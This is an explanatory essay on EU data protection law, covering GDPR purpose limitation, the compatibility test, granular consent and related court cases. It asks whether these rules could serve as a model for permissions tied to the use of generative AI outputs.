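# Purpose limitation and granular consent as a model for limiting how AI outputs are used

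## The legal background and the question about AI outputs

Purpose limitation is a rule in Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that collects information about people must state what the information is for, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with that purpose. Where the organisation relies on people's consent, it must ask for consent to each purpose separately, which lawyers call granular consent. For example, if a patient lets a hospital use her scans for a research project, her consent does not cover using them for advertising.

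Developers of generative AI face a related problem with their models' outputs. The models produce text, images, sound, scores and computer code, which people use in ways that no developer listed beforehand. This raises the question of whether permission to use an output could apply to some purposes and not others, as permission to use personal data does. Existing law answers part of that question, but the rest of the answer relies on analogy, because much of what models produce contains no personal data and falls outside the GDPR.

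### The vocabulary of the GDPR

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. A location record or an online identifier is personal data if someone could reasonably use it to single out a person, even indirectly. Processing covers practically anything one can do with such data, from collecting and storing to consulting, disclosing and erasing. The controller is the person or body that decides, alone or jointly with others, why and how to process the data. The controller bears most of the duties, including the duty to show that it has complied with purpose limitation.

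A controller also needs a legal basis, meaning one of the six grounds in Article 6 that make processing lawful:

- the data subject's consent;
- necessity for a contract with the data subject;
- a legal obligation on the controller;
- the vital interests of the data subject or another person;
- a task in the public interest or the exercise of official authority;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party.

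Consent is the data subject's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to the processing, shown by a statement or a clear action. The data subject may withdraw it at any time, but doing so does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

Legitimate interest lets a controller process personal data without asking for consent if the processing is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, and the data subject's interests and rights do not outweigh that interest. The controller makes this judgment first, and a regulator or court may later reject it.

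A company with a valid legal basis for processing data, such as a legitimate interest, must still name the purpose of the processing. If it later wants to use the data for something else, it must check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless it has fresh consent or a law allows the new use.

EU institutions are now renegotiating parts of this text. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and the member states announced their common position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states rejected the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data and added what they present as clarifications of the lawful ground for using personal data to train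 AI. The campaign group noyb objects to that addition, arguing in *AI* (2026) that the new Article 88bis would presume an overriding legitimate interest whenever a company processes data "in the context of AI". Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Even with a presumed legal basis, companies would still have to state a purpose, unless the final text removes that duty as well. The 2016 wording remains the law. The European Parliament had not settled its own position when the member states announced theirs, and Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the changes as planned on 17 November.

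### Where purpose limitation came from

The rule goes back at least to September 1980, when the OECD, an organisation of industrialised countries, adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*. Under the guidelines, as published in the OECD's 2013 edition, an organisation should specify its purposes no later than the time of collection and keep later uses to those purposes or to others "not incompatible" with them. Any further use needs the data subject's consent or the authority of law. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 made a similar rule a binding treaty obligation in 1981. In 1983 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down parts of a census law and recognised a right to informational self-determination, under which the state may use data it compels people to give only for purposes laid down in statute. The EU's Data Protection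 Directive of 1995 contained both parts of today's rule, which are a duty to have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose and a bar on incompatible further processing (Hunton Privacy Blog, *Article 29 Working Party Clarifies Purpose Limitation Principle*, 2013). Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights then made processing "for specified purposes" part of a fundamental right. The Article 29 Working Party (2013), then the joint body of European data protection authorities, said the rule protects predictability, so that people can tell what will happen to their data, while leaving some room for useful purposes nobody thought of at the start. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) adds that the principle limits collection before harm occurs and helps to keep a balance of power between data subjects and controllers.

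Some legal scholars doubt that purpose limitation can survive large-scale data analysis. Biega and Finck quote Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova, who argue that big data reaches its potential only if organisations repeatedly reuse data for different purposes, and Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins, who wrote in 2016 that purpose limitation would have to be abandoned. Biega and Finck disagree. They find that personalisation and profiling systems could often work with much less data than they collect, and they attribute the practical difficulties to other causes, including the lack of concrete guidance, the cost of removing personal data from a trained model, and weak enforcement. Their evidence concerns systems that rank search results or recommend products, where the operator knows what the system is for, but chatbot developers often don't know what their systems will be used for.

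### From training data to someone's use of an output

Several parties handle a person's data or what is made from it before an output is used. Ruschemeier's *Generative AI and Data Protection*, a study of how the GDPR applies to large language models, distinguishes between collecting training data, training the model, and applying the model to produce outputs. Using the output is a further step, and it is the decisive one for a permission tied to uses.

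Developers of large language models gather text mainly by scraping websites, and this text inevitably includes names, dates of birth and other identifying details. The developer is the controller because it decides what to collect and why. It has no relationship with the millions of people whose text it collects, and Ruschemeier concludes that this kind of scraping cannot rest on consent. Ruschemeier also doubts that the remaining legal basis, legitimate interest, would justify it. The EU's Court of Justice held in a case against Meta that Facebook users could not reasonably expect the company to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and Ruschemeier thinks the same reasoning counts against a company that builds a commercial model from other people's posts.

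In training, the developer's software runs the collected text through a neural network and adjusts the network's weights, a very large set of numbers, until it predicts text well. The developer controls this step too. The model does not store documents as an archive does, but researchers have extracted personal details from such models that were in their training data, and lawyers dispute whether the weights are personal data.

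Once a model is in service, control over it is usually divided. The company that provides the model sets the terms of access, but a second company may have built it into its own product. The user decides what to ask, and the model computes a response from probabilities. Today's leading systems are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products. Ruschemeier's examples of specialised versions of ChatGPT include ones that help with laundry stains, recipes and arguing in a negotiation. If a developer publishes the weights, anybody with suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer keeps little control beyond what it can enforce through its licence.

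The last stage is use, when the user copies the output into a letter, publishes it, acts on it, or relies on it in a decision about somebody else. The user is in charge at this point, and the provider may never learn what the user did with the output.

Under the GDPR, the controller at each step of processing is whoever determines the purposes and means of that step. The role can therefore pass from the developer to a business customer, or two companies can hold it jointly. The household exemption covers a person who uses a chatbot for purely private purposes, but the GDPR still applies to the company that supplies the means of processing. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the requirement to specify the purpose when data is collected. Ruschemeier argues that when a provider opens a model to many third parties through an interface, it is difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that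 their uses are compatible with the purposes for which the data was originally collected.

### A permission tied to a use

A use-bound permission on an output would, in its simplest form, allow some uses and forbid others. An actor might allow a synthetic copy of her voice to be used in audiobooks but not in advertisements. A model provider might allow its customers to use generated summaries of medical papers for teaching but not to decide how to treat patients.

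Permissions of this sort have to attach to the context of use, meaning who uses the output, on or for whom, for what function and with what consequence. Suppose a model writes a one-page assessment of a job applicant's career. The applicant may read it to prepare for an interview, or an employer may read it and reject her. Most people would want different rules for the two cases even though the text is identical, so the permissions can't depend on content alone.

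Every permission of this kind has a default for uses it does not list, including those neither side foresaw. Such uses are forbidden, allowed, or allowed only after asking, even if the drafter never considered the question. For personal data, the GDPR handles unlisted uses with its compatibility test. Nothing equivalent exists for AI outputs in general.

### Three kinds of output

How much of the GDPR applies depends on what the output contains.

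Some AI outputs contain personal data. If a chatbot answers a question about a named teacher with her employer and date of birth, that answer is personal data even if the details are wrong. Ruschemeier describes a complaint that noyb filed with the Austrian data protection authority because ChatGPT had given incorrect information about an individual and OpenAI had not corrected it. An output can contain personal data about someone who was not in the training data, since a model can generate a name that happens to belong to a real person. Purpose limitation is a legal duty for these outputs, so an employer who stores the chatbot's answer in a personnel file is processing personal data and needs both a purpose and a legal basis.

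Other outputs imitate a person, such as a cloned voice reading a script the speaker never saw. The GDPR often applies to these, because a recognisable voice or face relates to an identifiable person. But it does not cover purely household activity. Nor does it cover the dead, so a late singer's voice is left to national law. It also hardly applies to imitations too loose to be connected with a particular individual, such as a painting in the style of a whole school. Whether purpose limitation binds anyone therefore depends on the imitation and how it is used.

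The remaining outputs, such as a recipe, a function that sorts a list, or a picture of an invented landscape, contain no personal data. The GDPR covers only information that relates to an identifiable person, so it does not limit how people use these outputs, even dangerous ones. If a model writes code that breaks into computers, other laws may forbid its use, but purpose limitation does not apply. For such outputs, the GDPR can serve only as an analogy that shows how to tie a permission to a purpose.

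An output can also change category when someone uses it. A generic scoring formula for loan applications contains no personal data when a model writes it. A bank that runs the formula on its customers processes their personal data and produces new data about them. The GDPR governs that processing but not the formula itself.

### Who could grant the permission

At least four parties might set the terms of a permission that limits how AI outputs are used: a person whose data went into the model or the output, a person whom the output imitates, the model's provider, and a legislator. The GDPR's consent rules were designed for the person whose data a controller wants to use. She can agree to one purpose, decline another, and later withdraw her consent.

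The consent model is an imperfect fit even for someone whose words were scraped to train an AI model. If the scraping relies on legitimate interest, nobody asked for her consent, so she had no chance to attach conditions to it. She is also often not the person an output describes, and her consent would not protect that person.

A person whom an output imitates can rely on the GDPR where it applies, and otherwise needs a contract or a law on voice and likeness. Purpose limitation under the GDPR normally binds companies, but an AI provider uses its terms of service to impose limits on its customers, for its own reasons. Those limits may well prevent harm, but they bind only the customers who accept them, and they do not by themselves give data subjects any of the power that Biega and Finck see purpose limitation as protecting.

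A law can apply to everyone in a territory without their agreement. The OECD guidelines already allow new uses of data either with the data subject's consent or by the authority of law, and a statute can also forbid uses. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn pictures of real people into fake nudes. The ban, announced in the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), is part of a set of amendments to the EU's general law on AI. It shows that a legislature can prohibit one use of image generation while leaving the rest of the technology on the market.

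## How a purpose is specified and how a new use is tested

Under the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process the data further "in a manner that is incompatible" with them. Article 6(4) lists what the controller must consider before deciding that a new use is compatible. Both provisions are legally binding when an AI output contains personal data, but are only an analogy for other outputs.

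Opinion 03/2013 of the Article 29 Working Party, issued in April 2013, explains how regulators read the rule. It does not bind courts, and it interprets the 1995 directive, but the GDPR kept nearly the same wording. The main judgment is the EU Court of Justice's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), known as *Digi*.

### What each word of Article 5(1)(b) requires

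"Specified" concerns timing and detail. In *Digi* the CJEU held that a controller must identify its purposes no later than when it collects the data, and must state them clearly. Opinion 03/2013 gives "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as examples of statements that are usually too vague without more detail. A website that collects data to improve users' experience might use it to fix a slow page or to build a psychological profile of every visitor, and a reader couldn't tell which from the phrase.

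The Opinion requires more detail from some controllers than from others. A small-town shop that keeps a few facts about local customers can describe its purposes briefly, while a multinational retailer that analyses behaviour to target its offers has to explain much more. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *European regulators opine on purpose limitation principle* (2013), a law firm's summary, controllers should break general purposes into "sub-purposes" and use layered notices, which put the main points first and the detail behind them. For example, an office that handles social benefit claims can name that as its overall purpose and then list the steps, such as checking the claimant's identity and consulting other agencies' records. It cannot use the overall purpose to cover activities that have little to do with the claim. The summary also says that controllers should not rely on general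 terms and conditions to justify new processing that people have not agreed to.

"Explicit" means the controller has expressed the purpose so that its staff, contractors, the regulator and the data subjects all understand it the same way. Even a precise purpose is not explicit if only the marketing department knows it.

On the Working Party's reading, a "legitimate" purpose must have one of the six legal bases in Article 6 and also comply with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law. This requirement is easily confused with legitimate interest, which is only one of the six bases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party in 2018, finished its guidance on legitimate interest in November 2026. Under that guidance, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), an interest counts only if it is lawful, clearly articulated, and "present and effective". A company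 therefore cannot rely on legitimate interest to keep recordings for a use it may think of later.

The last requirement is a double negative, and the Working Party attached weight to that. The legislator prohibited incompatible uses rather than requiring every new use to match the old purpose, so a different purpose is not automatically forbidden. The GDPR therefore neither permits nor forbids unlisted uses by default. The controller must first test whether the new use is compatible with the old purpose, and if it is, the controller does not have to ask the data subject.

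### The five factors in Article 6(4)

The controller carries out the compatibility test itself before the new use begins, and must be able to justify the result to a regulator. Article 6(4) lists five factors without weighting them, and the words "inter alia" mean the list is not exhaustive.

The controller looks at the **link** between the original purpose and the new one. An online grocer that took an address to deliver a box of vegetables can use it for next week's box. Selling the address to an insurer has no connection with delivery.

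**Context** covers the circumstances in which the data were collected, particularly the relationship between the data subject and the controller. Recital 50, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, ties it to what people can reasonably expect. In an example annexed to Opinion 03/2013, a company films its entrance and puts up a sign saying the cameras are for security. The footage shows a receptionist chatting and smoking when she should be answering the phone. Employees who read the sign would not expect the company to use the cameras to check their work, which strongly suggests that this use is incompatible.

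**Nature of the data.** Some data call for more caution, especially the special categories in Article 9, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, and data about criminal convictions and offences. Article 9 separately prohibits processing the special categories unless an exception applies, so a controller that wants to reuse health data must meet one of those exceptions as well as pass the compatibility test.

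**Consequences.** The controller has to consider how the new use could affect the people concerned. The Working Party distinguished analysis that looks for general trends from analysis that leads to decisions about individuals. According to a law firm's account, quoted in a summary on a mailing list of ICANN (which coordinates internet domain names), "specific opt-in consent will almost always be necessary" where big data directly affects individuals.

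The GDPR mentions two safeguards, encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The Working Party also recommended functional separation, under which data reused for statistics or research must not be available for decisions about the people in it. The Working Party accepted that good safeguards can partly make up for a change of purpose.

In *Digi* the CJEU said that the criteria reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the further processing, and keep that processing within people's legitimate expectations. This emphasizes the link and the context more than the list of criteria itself does. It also makes it harder to argue that encryption alone can make a use compatible when nobody would have expected it.

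### How the Court applied the test in *Digi*

After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's leading internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It made the copy to run tests and correct errors, but then forgot to delete it. In September 2019 an ethical hacker gained access to data on around 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi closed the security hole and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, around €248,000, because it had kept the test database for nearly 18 months without any purpose.

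The parties disagreed about what the test database was for. Digi said its purpose had not changed, since it had wanted to keep subscribers' data accessible until the errors were corrected. The authority said that testing and correcting errors was a separate purpose. The CJEU held that the compatibility test applies only if the new purpose differs from the original one. Copying the data was "further" processing either way, since that term covers everything done after collection.

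The Court told the Hungarian judges to compare testing and error correction with the original purpose of concluding and performing subscription contracts. It saw a specific link, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service that customers had paid for. Customers could also expect such repairs. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the tests had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, although the Hungarian court had to verify this. According to Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the test database later proved compatible with the original purpose.

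Digi still could not justify keeping the copy. A separate GDPR principle, storage limitation, forbids a controller from keeping identifiable data longer than its purpose requires, and the Court considered it irrelevant that Digi had forgotten to delete it. Permission to keep data for a compatible new use therefore ends when that use is complete. Digi's permission to keep the copy ended once the errors were corrected, even though the customers' contracts continued.

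*Digi* remains the most useful ruling on compatibility. McCann FitzGerald's *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026) lists eleven notable EU data protection judgments from 2025, and none of them concerns the compatibility test. Two judgments from June 2026 address related questions. In *NTH Haustechnik*, summarised in ACA-Europe's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026), the Court said that each transfer of data to a new controller involves a new collection by that controller. A firm that buys another company's customer records would therefore be collecting them and would need its own purpose and legal basis. *Darashev* concerned a change of purpose that rests on legislation.

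### New uses that need no compatibility test

A controller can skip the compatibility test if the new use serves the original purpose, if the data subject consents to the new purpose, or if an EU or national law allows the new use and is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public interests. The GDPR also presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards.

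In *Norra Stockholm Bygg*, a Swedish case from 2023, one party to a civil lawsuit wanted the other side's electronic staff register, which existed for tax inspections. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* explains that national law could permit this change of purpose if it was necessary and proportionate. In *Darashev*, colleagues arrested a Bulgarian police officer on suspicion of robbery. According to ICTRecht's *Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the victims did not recognise him, his fingerprints were not on their belongings, and the authorities released him after 24 hours and dropped the matter. His personnel file still recorded that he had been a suspect, and his employer repeatedly refused him promotion because of it. The Court did not work through the five factors. It held that a legal obligation could justify keeping the record if the obligation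 was clear, precise, foreseeable, in the public interest and proportionate, according to *CJEU Case C-312/24 / Judgment* (2026), a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. A legislature can therefore authorise reuse that a private employer would struggle to defend, but the legislation must still address much the same concerns about predictability and harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether the test in Article 6(4) can apply to data that a controller originally collected with consent. The test applies where processing for another purpose "is not based on the data subject's consent". Grammatically, this phrase refers to the new processing. On that reading, the clause only makes the test unnecessary when there is fresh consent, and a controller could still apply the five factors to data it had collected with consent. Recital 50 seems to help such a controller, since it says that a compatible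 use needs no separate legal basis.

The opposing argument is that people consent to specific purposes, and that this specificity would be worthless if a controller could extend their agreement by its own assessment. DLA Piper's *EDPB guidelines on scientific research* (2026) describes compatibility and a lawful basis as "distinct and cumulative requirements", and sees a practical obstacle where the original basis was consent. Sidley's *Scientific Research and the GDPR* (2026) also warns that consent may no longer be an appropriate basis for the new use. Even for research, where the law presumes compatibility, the EDPB requires controllers to check that the legal basis of the original processing suits the new processing. *Digi* supports this argument too, because the CJEU said there that any processing must both respect the principles in Article 5 and satisfy one of the conditions in Article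 6.

The second view is more persuasive in practice, even if the first fits the grammar better. A patient who agreed to one study has not agreed to another just because the two are related. The controller needs to ask her again or find another legal basis that fits, and it would have trouble calling its use of another basis fair if it had told her the choice was hers.

Even when a new use passes the test, Article 13(3) requires the controller to first tell the people who supplied the data what the new purpose is. The controller must also give them any further information that fairness requires, such as how long it will keep the data and what rights they have. Article 14(4) sets a parallel duty for data that came from somewhere else. Notice gives people a chance to object or complain before the new use starts, but the duty does not require their agreement, and giving notice does not make an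 incompatible use compatible.

### One set of recordings, three uses

Suppose a broadband company records its customer-support calls. It tells callers at the start that it does so "to handle your enquiry and keep a record of what we agreed", and it has given its support staff the same explanation. The company does not rely on consent. It now wants to use the recordings to resolve complaints, train a support chatbot, and score its employees.

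| Factor | Resolving complaints | Training a support chatbot | Scoring employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Very close, since the complaint concerns what someone said on the call | Indirect: both uses serve customer support, but the chatbot mostly helps future callers | Weak, because the stated purpose concerns customers |
| Context | The caller expects the company to check the recording | The caller wanted a repair and had little choice about the recording | The employee depends on the employer and cannot easily refuse |
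| Nature of the data | Account details, sometimes money or health problems | The same details, across every call | Voice, wording, speed and mistakes |
| Consequences | Usually helps the caller | Small for most callers, unless the chatbot repeats their details | May affect pay, promotion or dismissal |
| Safeguards | Restricted access, deletion after the case closes | Removal of names and numbers, tests for memorised details | Human review, a right to contest the score |

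Using call recordings to resolve complaints hardly needs the test, because the company makes them to show what the parties agreed, and a complaint is the obvious reason to check. An assessor might only ask how long the company keeps them.

Reasonable assessors would differ about the chatbot. One would rely on *Digi* and argue that improving the support a company owes its customers is close to fixing errors in a subscriber database. If the company uses the transcripts only for training and removes names and account numbers, the callers lose little. Another would answer that Digi had to correct its errors to deliver the service at all, whereas a broadband company can answer the phone without a chatbot. Digi's tests also had a natural end, while a company can retrain a chatbot for years. Callers who mention an illness to explain a late payment raise a further problem, because Article 9 applies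 to that information and software does not reliably find every such remark in ordinary speech.

Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the original purpose. The chatbot looks like a continuation if that purpose was "customer support", but it is something new if the purpose was "handling this caller's enquiry". The wording of the recorded message favours the narrower description. *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) also treats training, validating and applying a model as legally distinct steps, each of which may change the purpose. A company could therefore pass the test for training the chatbot but fail it for using the finished system to profile the next caller.

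Scoring employees is the hardest use to defend. The employee is a data subject as well as the caller, and is in a similar position to the filmed receptionist. A more lenient assessor might accept using calls for occasional coaching, since many call centres review calls for quality and staff know it. That argument is weaker when software scores every call and a manager uses the ranking to choose whom to dismiss. If the software infers emotions from employees' voices, the purpose is probably not legitimate, because the EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

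The score is an AI output that contains personal data, so the company has to specify a purpose for it too. If the company produces scores for coaching and later wants to use them to decide redundancies, it must run the test again, this time on the scores.

Even if the company concludes that the chatbot or the scoring is compatible with the original purpose, it must inform callers and staff before the new use begins. It would do better to decide on these uses before it records the calls. A clear statement about quality reviews would change what employees can expect, but it would not make every form of scoring lawful.

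### Purposes that are too wide or too narrow

The Working Party wanted purposes to be neither too general nor too specific, as the title of Mondaq's *Neither too general so as to be meaningless* suggests. Purposes that are too general defeat the rule in a different way from purposes that are too specific.

Suppose the broadband company had declared that it records calls "to run and improve our business". Complaints, chatbots and employee scores would all fall within that purpose, so no new use would differ from the original one and the compatibility test would never apply. Such a statement is not specific enough, and the company would breach Article 5 from the day it started recording. But a regulator or a court has to find that breach, and the company faces no consequences for its vague purpose until someone complains.

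A purpose that is too narrow burdens the company immediately. If it records a call only "to repair this customer's router", it needs an assessment and a fresh notice when the fault turns out to be in the cable. Customers who receive a notice for every small change will stop reading them, including the important ones. The harm from a purpose that is too wide comes much later and falls mostly on other people, so the company learns to write wider purposes. This imbalance is a serious weakness. Sub-purposes help where the company can foresee the main uses, but they do little for uses nobody has thought of.

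A permission for AI outputs would face the same pressure, but no law would require it to specify a purpose. A licence that allowed "all business uses" of a generated text would specify as little as the broadband company's statement, and no data protection authority could object to it if the text was not about anybody.

### Can large-scale data analysis satisfy the rule?

Critics of purpose limitation see a problem that better drafting would not fix. Tal Zarsky, a law professor at the University of Haifa, argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that analysts of big data often use it in ways that neither the collector nor the data subject had imagined when it was collected. If the value lies in patterns that nobody expected, a controller cannot name the purpose beforehand, and the compatibility test will tend to exclude the most surprising results. Axel Voss and Yann Padova went further in 2015. In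 a passage that Biega and Finck quote, they said that innovation requires organisations to be able to process data "without a pre-determined purpose".

The critics are right that some unplanned uses are valuable. Biega and Finck give the example of recordings from voice-operated devices, which developers can use to train software that predicts a speaker's health. The example also shows why the rule exists, because a person who asks a device to play music has not agreed to let its manufacturer look for signs of disease, and an insurer might want the results.

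Biega and Finck reply mainly with evidence from computer science. In a 2008 study they cite, Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz found that each additional fact about a user improved personalised search less than the one before. Later work also found diminishing returns in translation, image recognition and recommendations. In simulations, some systems still performed well after researchers discarded old data or shuffled search queries and ratings between users' profiles. Engineers also remove unhelpful data because noise can make a model worse. On this evidence, the claim that useful systems must collect all data and reuse it forever is exaggerated.

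They acknowledge that using less data may make a system noticeably worse for particular people or groups, even if its average accuracy barely changes. Without sensitive attributes, a company may also be unable to check whether its product discriminates.

But most of this evidence supports data minimisation, the related rule that a controller may use only the data it needs. It shows that a recommender system can work with fewer ratings, but it doesn't address Zarsky's point about the difficulty of predicting what else people will want to do with those ratings. AI developers have also kept collecting more data despite diminishing returns, because the improvement is regular and even a small gain can be worth paying for. And Biega and Finck concede that rich data allow so many inferences about people that the implications are difficult to assess at the outset.

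Their reply refutes the claim that data-driven systems in general cannot respect purpose limitation, since the operator of a recommender or a fraud detector can state its purpose. For exploratory analysis, the critics have identified a real drawback, and the disagreement is over whether to accept it. Funta and Kohlenz do. They read Article 6(4) as giving controllers limited flexibility and argue that it should not become a way around the rule.

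Other critics would move the legal limits from the collection of data to its use. A use-bound permission on AI outputs would do something close to this, and the approach is attractive where collection happened long ago or involved no personal data. Somebody would still have to specify which uses are acceptable, and "beneficial uses" would be no clearer than "improving users' experience".

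## How consent is divided by purpose

One way to decide which uses are acceptable is to ask the person concerned to consent to each one. The GDPR requires this of any controller that relies on consent. Like the compatibility test, the consent rules are legally binding for AI outputs that contain personal data. They are an analogy for other outputs, though a contract or licence could copy them.

By default, consent restricts unlisted uses more strictly than the compatibility test does. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), the EDPB describes a cable network whose subscribers have agreed to film suggestions based on what they watch. If the network later wants to let other companies use the same data to target advertising, it must ask subscribers for new consent.

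### The four conditions of valid consent

If consent is not freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, it is invalid, and processing that depends on it is unlawful.

A person consents freely only if she can refuse, or withdraw later, without being harmed for it. The EDPB therefore thinks that employers and public authorities can seldom rely on consent. An employer can ask staff whether a film crew may record them, but only if those who refuse get equivalent desks elsewhere. A retailer may stop sending personalised discounts to a customer who no longer wants it to study her purchases, because losing an incentive does not count as harm. But if a lifestyle app works less well once a user withdraws access to her phone's motion sensor, her consent was never valid, and the company must delete the data it gathered.

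Specific consent relates to a purpose that the controller has already set. This guards against function creep, the gradual widening of purposes after people have agreed. Consent is informed if the person knows at least who the controller is, what each purpose is, what kind of data the controller will use and that she can withdraw her consent. If other controllers intend to rely on the same consent, the request must name them all.

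Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act. Ticking a box counts, as does swiping a bar if the screen explains what the swipe means, but scrolling down a page never does. A controller that relies on consent to process health data or another special category of data needs an express statement, such as a signed form.

### Bundled purposes and tied services

The rule on granular consent comes from Recitals 32 and 43 of the GDPR. Under Recital 32, one consent can cover many operations that serve the same purpose, but processing with several purposes needs consent for all of them. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree to some operations and refuse others where separate consent would be appropriate.

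The EDPB's example is a retailer that asks customers, in a single request, for consent to email them marketing and to share their details with other companies in its group. These are two purposes, so the single consent is invalid. A separate consent to sharing could cover several companies if the retailer names them and they all use the details for the same purpose. The law therefore requires separate consent for each purpose, but not necessarily for each recipient.

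Article 7(4) deals with services that people can have only if they consent to uses of their data that the service does not need. A photo-editing app that insists on location data for advertising does not get valid consent, because it does not need the data to edit photos. A bank does not get valid consent either if it would close a customer's account, or in some cases raise her fees, because she refused to let other companies market to her. The rule does not affect data needed to carry out a contract, such as a delivery address, because the contract is then the legal basis.

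Guidelines 05/2020 leave "very limited space" for consent to be valid when a company makes a service conditional on consent to extra data processing. The company can instead offer an equivalent service without that processing, but it cannot rely on a competitor's service, which may differ or change. The guidelines also reject cookie walls, which block a website until the visitor accepts cookies.

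### What withdrawal undoes

Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that collects marketing consent with one click during ticket sales but accepts withdrawals only by telephone, on business days between 8am and 5pm. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free.

If a customer of an online shop withdraws her consent to personalised marketing, the shop must stop the marketing and delete the profile it built for that purpose, unless another purpose with its own legal basis justifies keeping the profile. The messages it has already sent remain lawful. It can keep her address and order history as far as it needs them for the sales contract, because those data never depended on her consent. The EDPB does not allow the shop to claim afterwards that it had a legitimate interest in the marketing.

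Withdrawing consent must also take effect at companies that received the data. In *Proximus*, a 2022 case about telephone directories, the CJEU held that when several controllers rely on the same consent, a subscriber can withdraw it by contacting any one of them, and that controller must inform the others. It is harder to say whether withdrawal can extend to a model that a company has already trained, and deleting the customer's record does not settle this.

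### Google, Planet49, Orange Romania and Meta

In January 2019 the French regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million over how it obtained consent from people creating an account while setting up an Android phone. Users had to accept the terms of service and agree to all the ways Google processed their information at once. Those who opened "More options" found personalised advertising already switched on. The CNIL found that consent was not informed, because Google had scattered the explanation across several documents. It also found that a single agreement to everything was neither specific nor unambiguous. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020.

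The CJEU's *Planet49* (2019) concerned an online lottery in Germany. To enter, people had to tick a box allowing sponsors to contact them with offers. A second box, which Planet49 had already ticked, let the company use cookies to track their browsing for advertising. The Court held that leaving a box ticked is not consent, because nobody can tell whether the user agreed or did not notice it. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery was not consent to cookies, since that consent must relate specifically to cookies.

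The Court also held that the cookie rule, which comes from the EU's 2002 ePrivacy Directive, applies even if the information on the device is not personal data. EU law therefore already requires purpose-based consent for some information that the GDPR does not cover. The Court did not decide whether Planet49 could make entry conditional on accepting advertising, because the German court had not asked.

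In *Orange Romania* (2020), a mobile phone company kept copies of customers' identity documents. Its contracts stated that customers had agreed to this, but sales staff had ticked the consent box before the customer signed, and anyone who objected had to fill in an extra form. The CJEU held that signing such a contract does not prove consent. The company had to show that customers actively agreed, that it had not misled them about whether they could refuse and still get a contract, and that the extra form did not unduly restrict their choice.

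*Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) began when the German competition authority prohibited Facebook from requiring its users to let it combine their data from other websites, apps and Meta services. The CJEU held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance counts as evidence of pressure, and the company must prove that users chose freely. Users must be able to refuse each kind of unnecessary processing without giving up the whole service, and the company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The Court also thought it appropriate to ask for separate consent for data from inside Facebook and data from elsewhere.

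The phrase about a fee started a new dispute. Meta began selling ad-free subscriptions later in 2023, and in April 2024 the EDPB advised that large platforms will usually fail to obtain valid consent if users can only choose between paying and consenting to tracking. Few people can afford to pay for every service they use, so a fee can make refusal possible only in theory.

### The advertising industry's standard list

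IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, runs the Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF), which gives websites a common list of purposes and a common way to record visitors' choices. It is the most useful large-scale test of whether companies can use a standard vocabulary to pass people's permissions to one another. The list in IAB Europe's *Transparency & Consent Framework Policies* (2025) has the following parts.

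| Part of the list | Number | What the user can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes, such as creating advertising profiles or measuring content | 11 | Consent, or objection where a company relies on legitimate interest |
| Special purposes, such as preventing fraud and delivering advertisements | 3 | Nothing within the framework |
| Features, such as linking a user's devices | 3 | Nothing separate from the purposes they serve |
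| Special features, such as precise location | 2 | A separate opt-in |
| Stacks, which group purposes or special features for the first screen | 45 | One description for the whole group |

The banner software turns the visitor's choices into a line of code called a TC String and stores it on the visitor's device. *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024), a study of websites that ask visitors to pay or accept cookies, explains that the string records which purposes and companies are covered by consent or by legitimate interest. When the website auctions an advertising space, the string accompanies the request for bids so that each company can check whether it may process the data, according to the law firm Freshfields. If the string is unreadable, Google treats the request as eligible only for limited advertisements.

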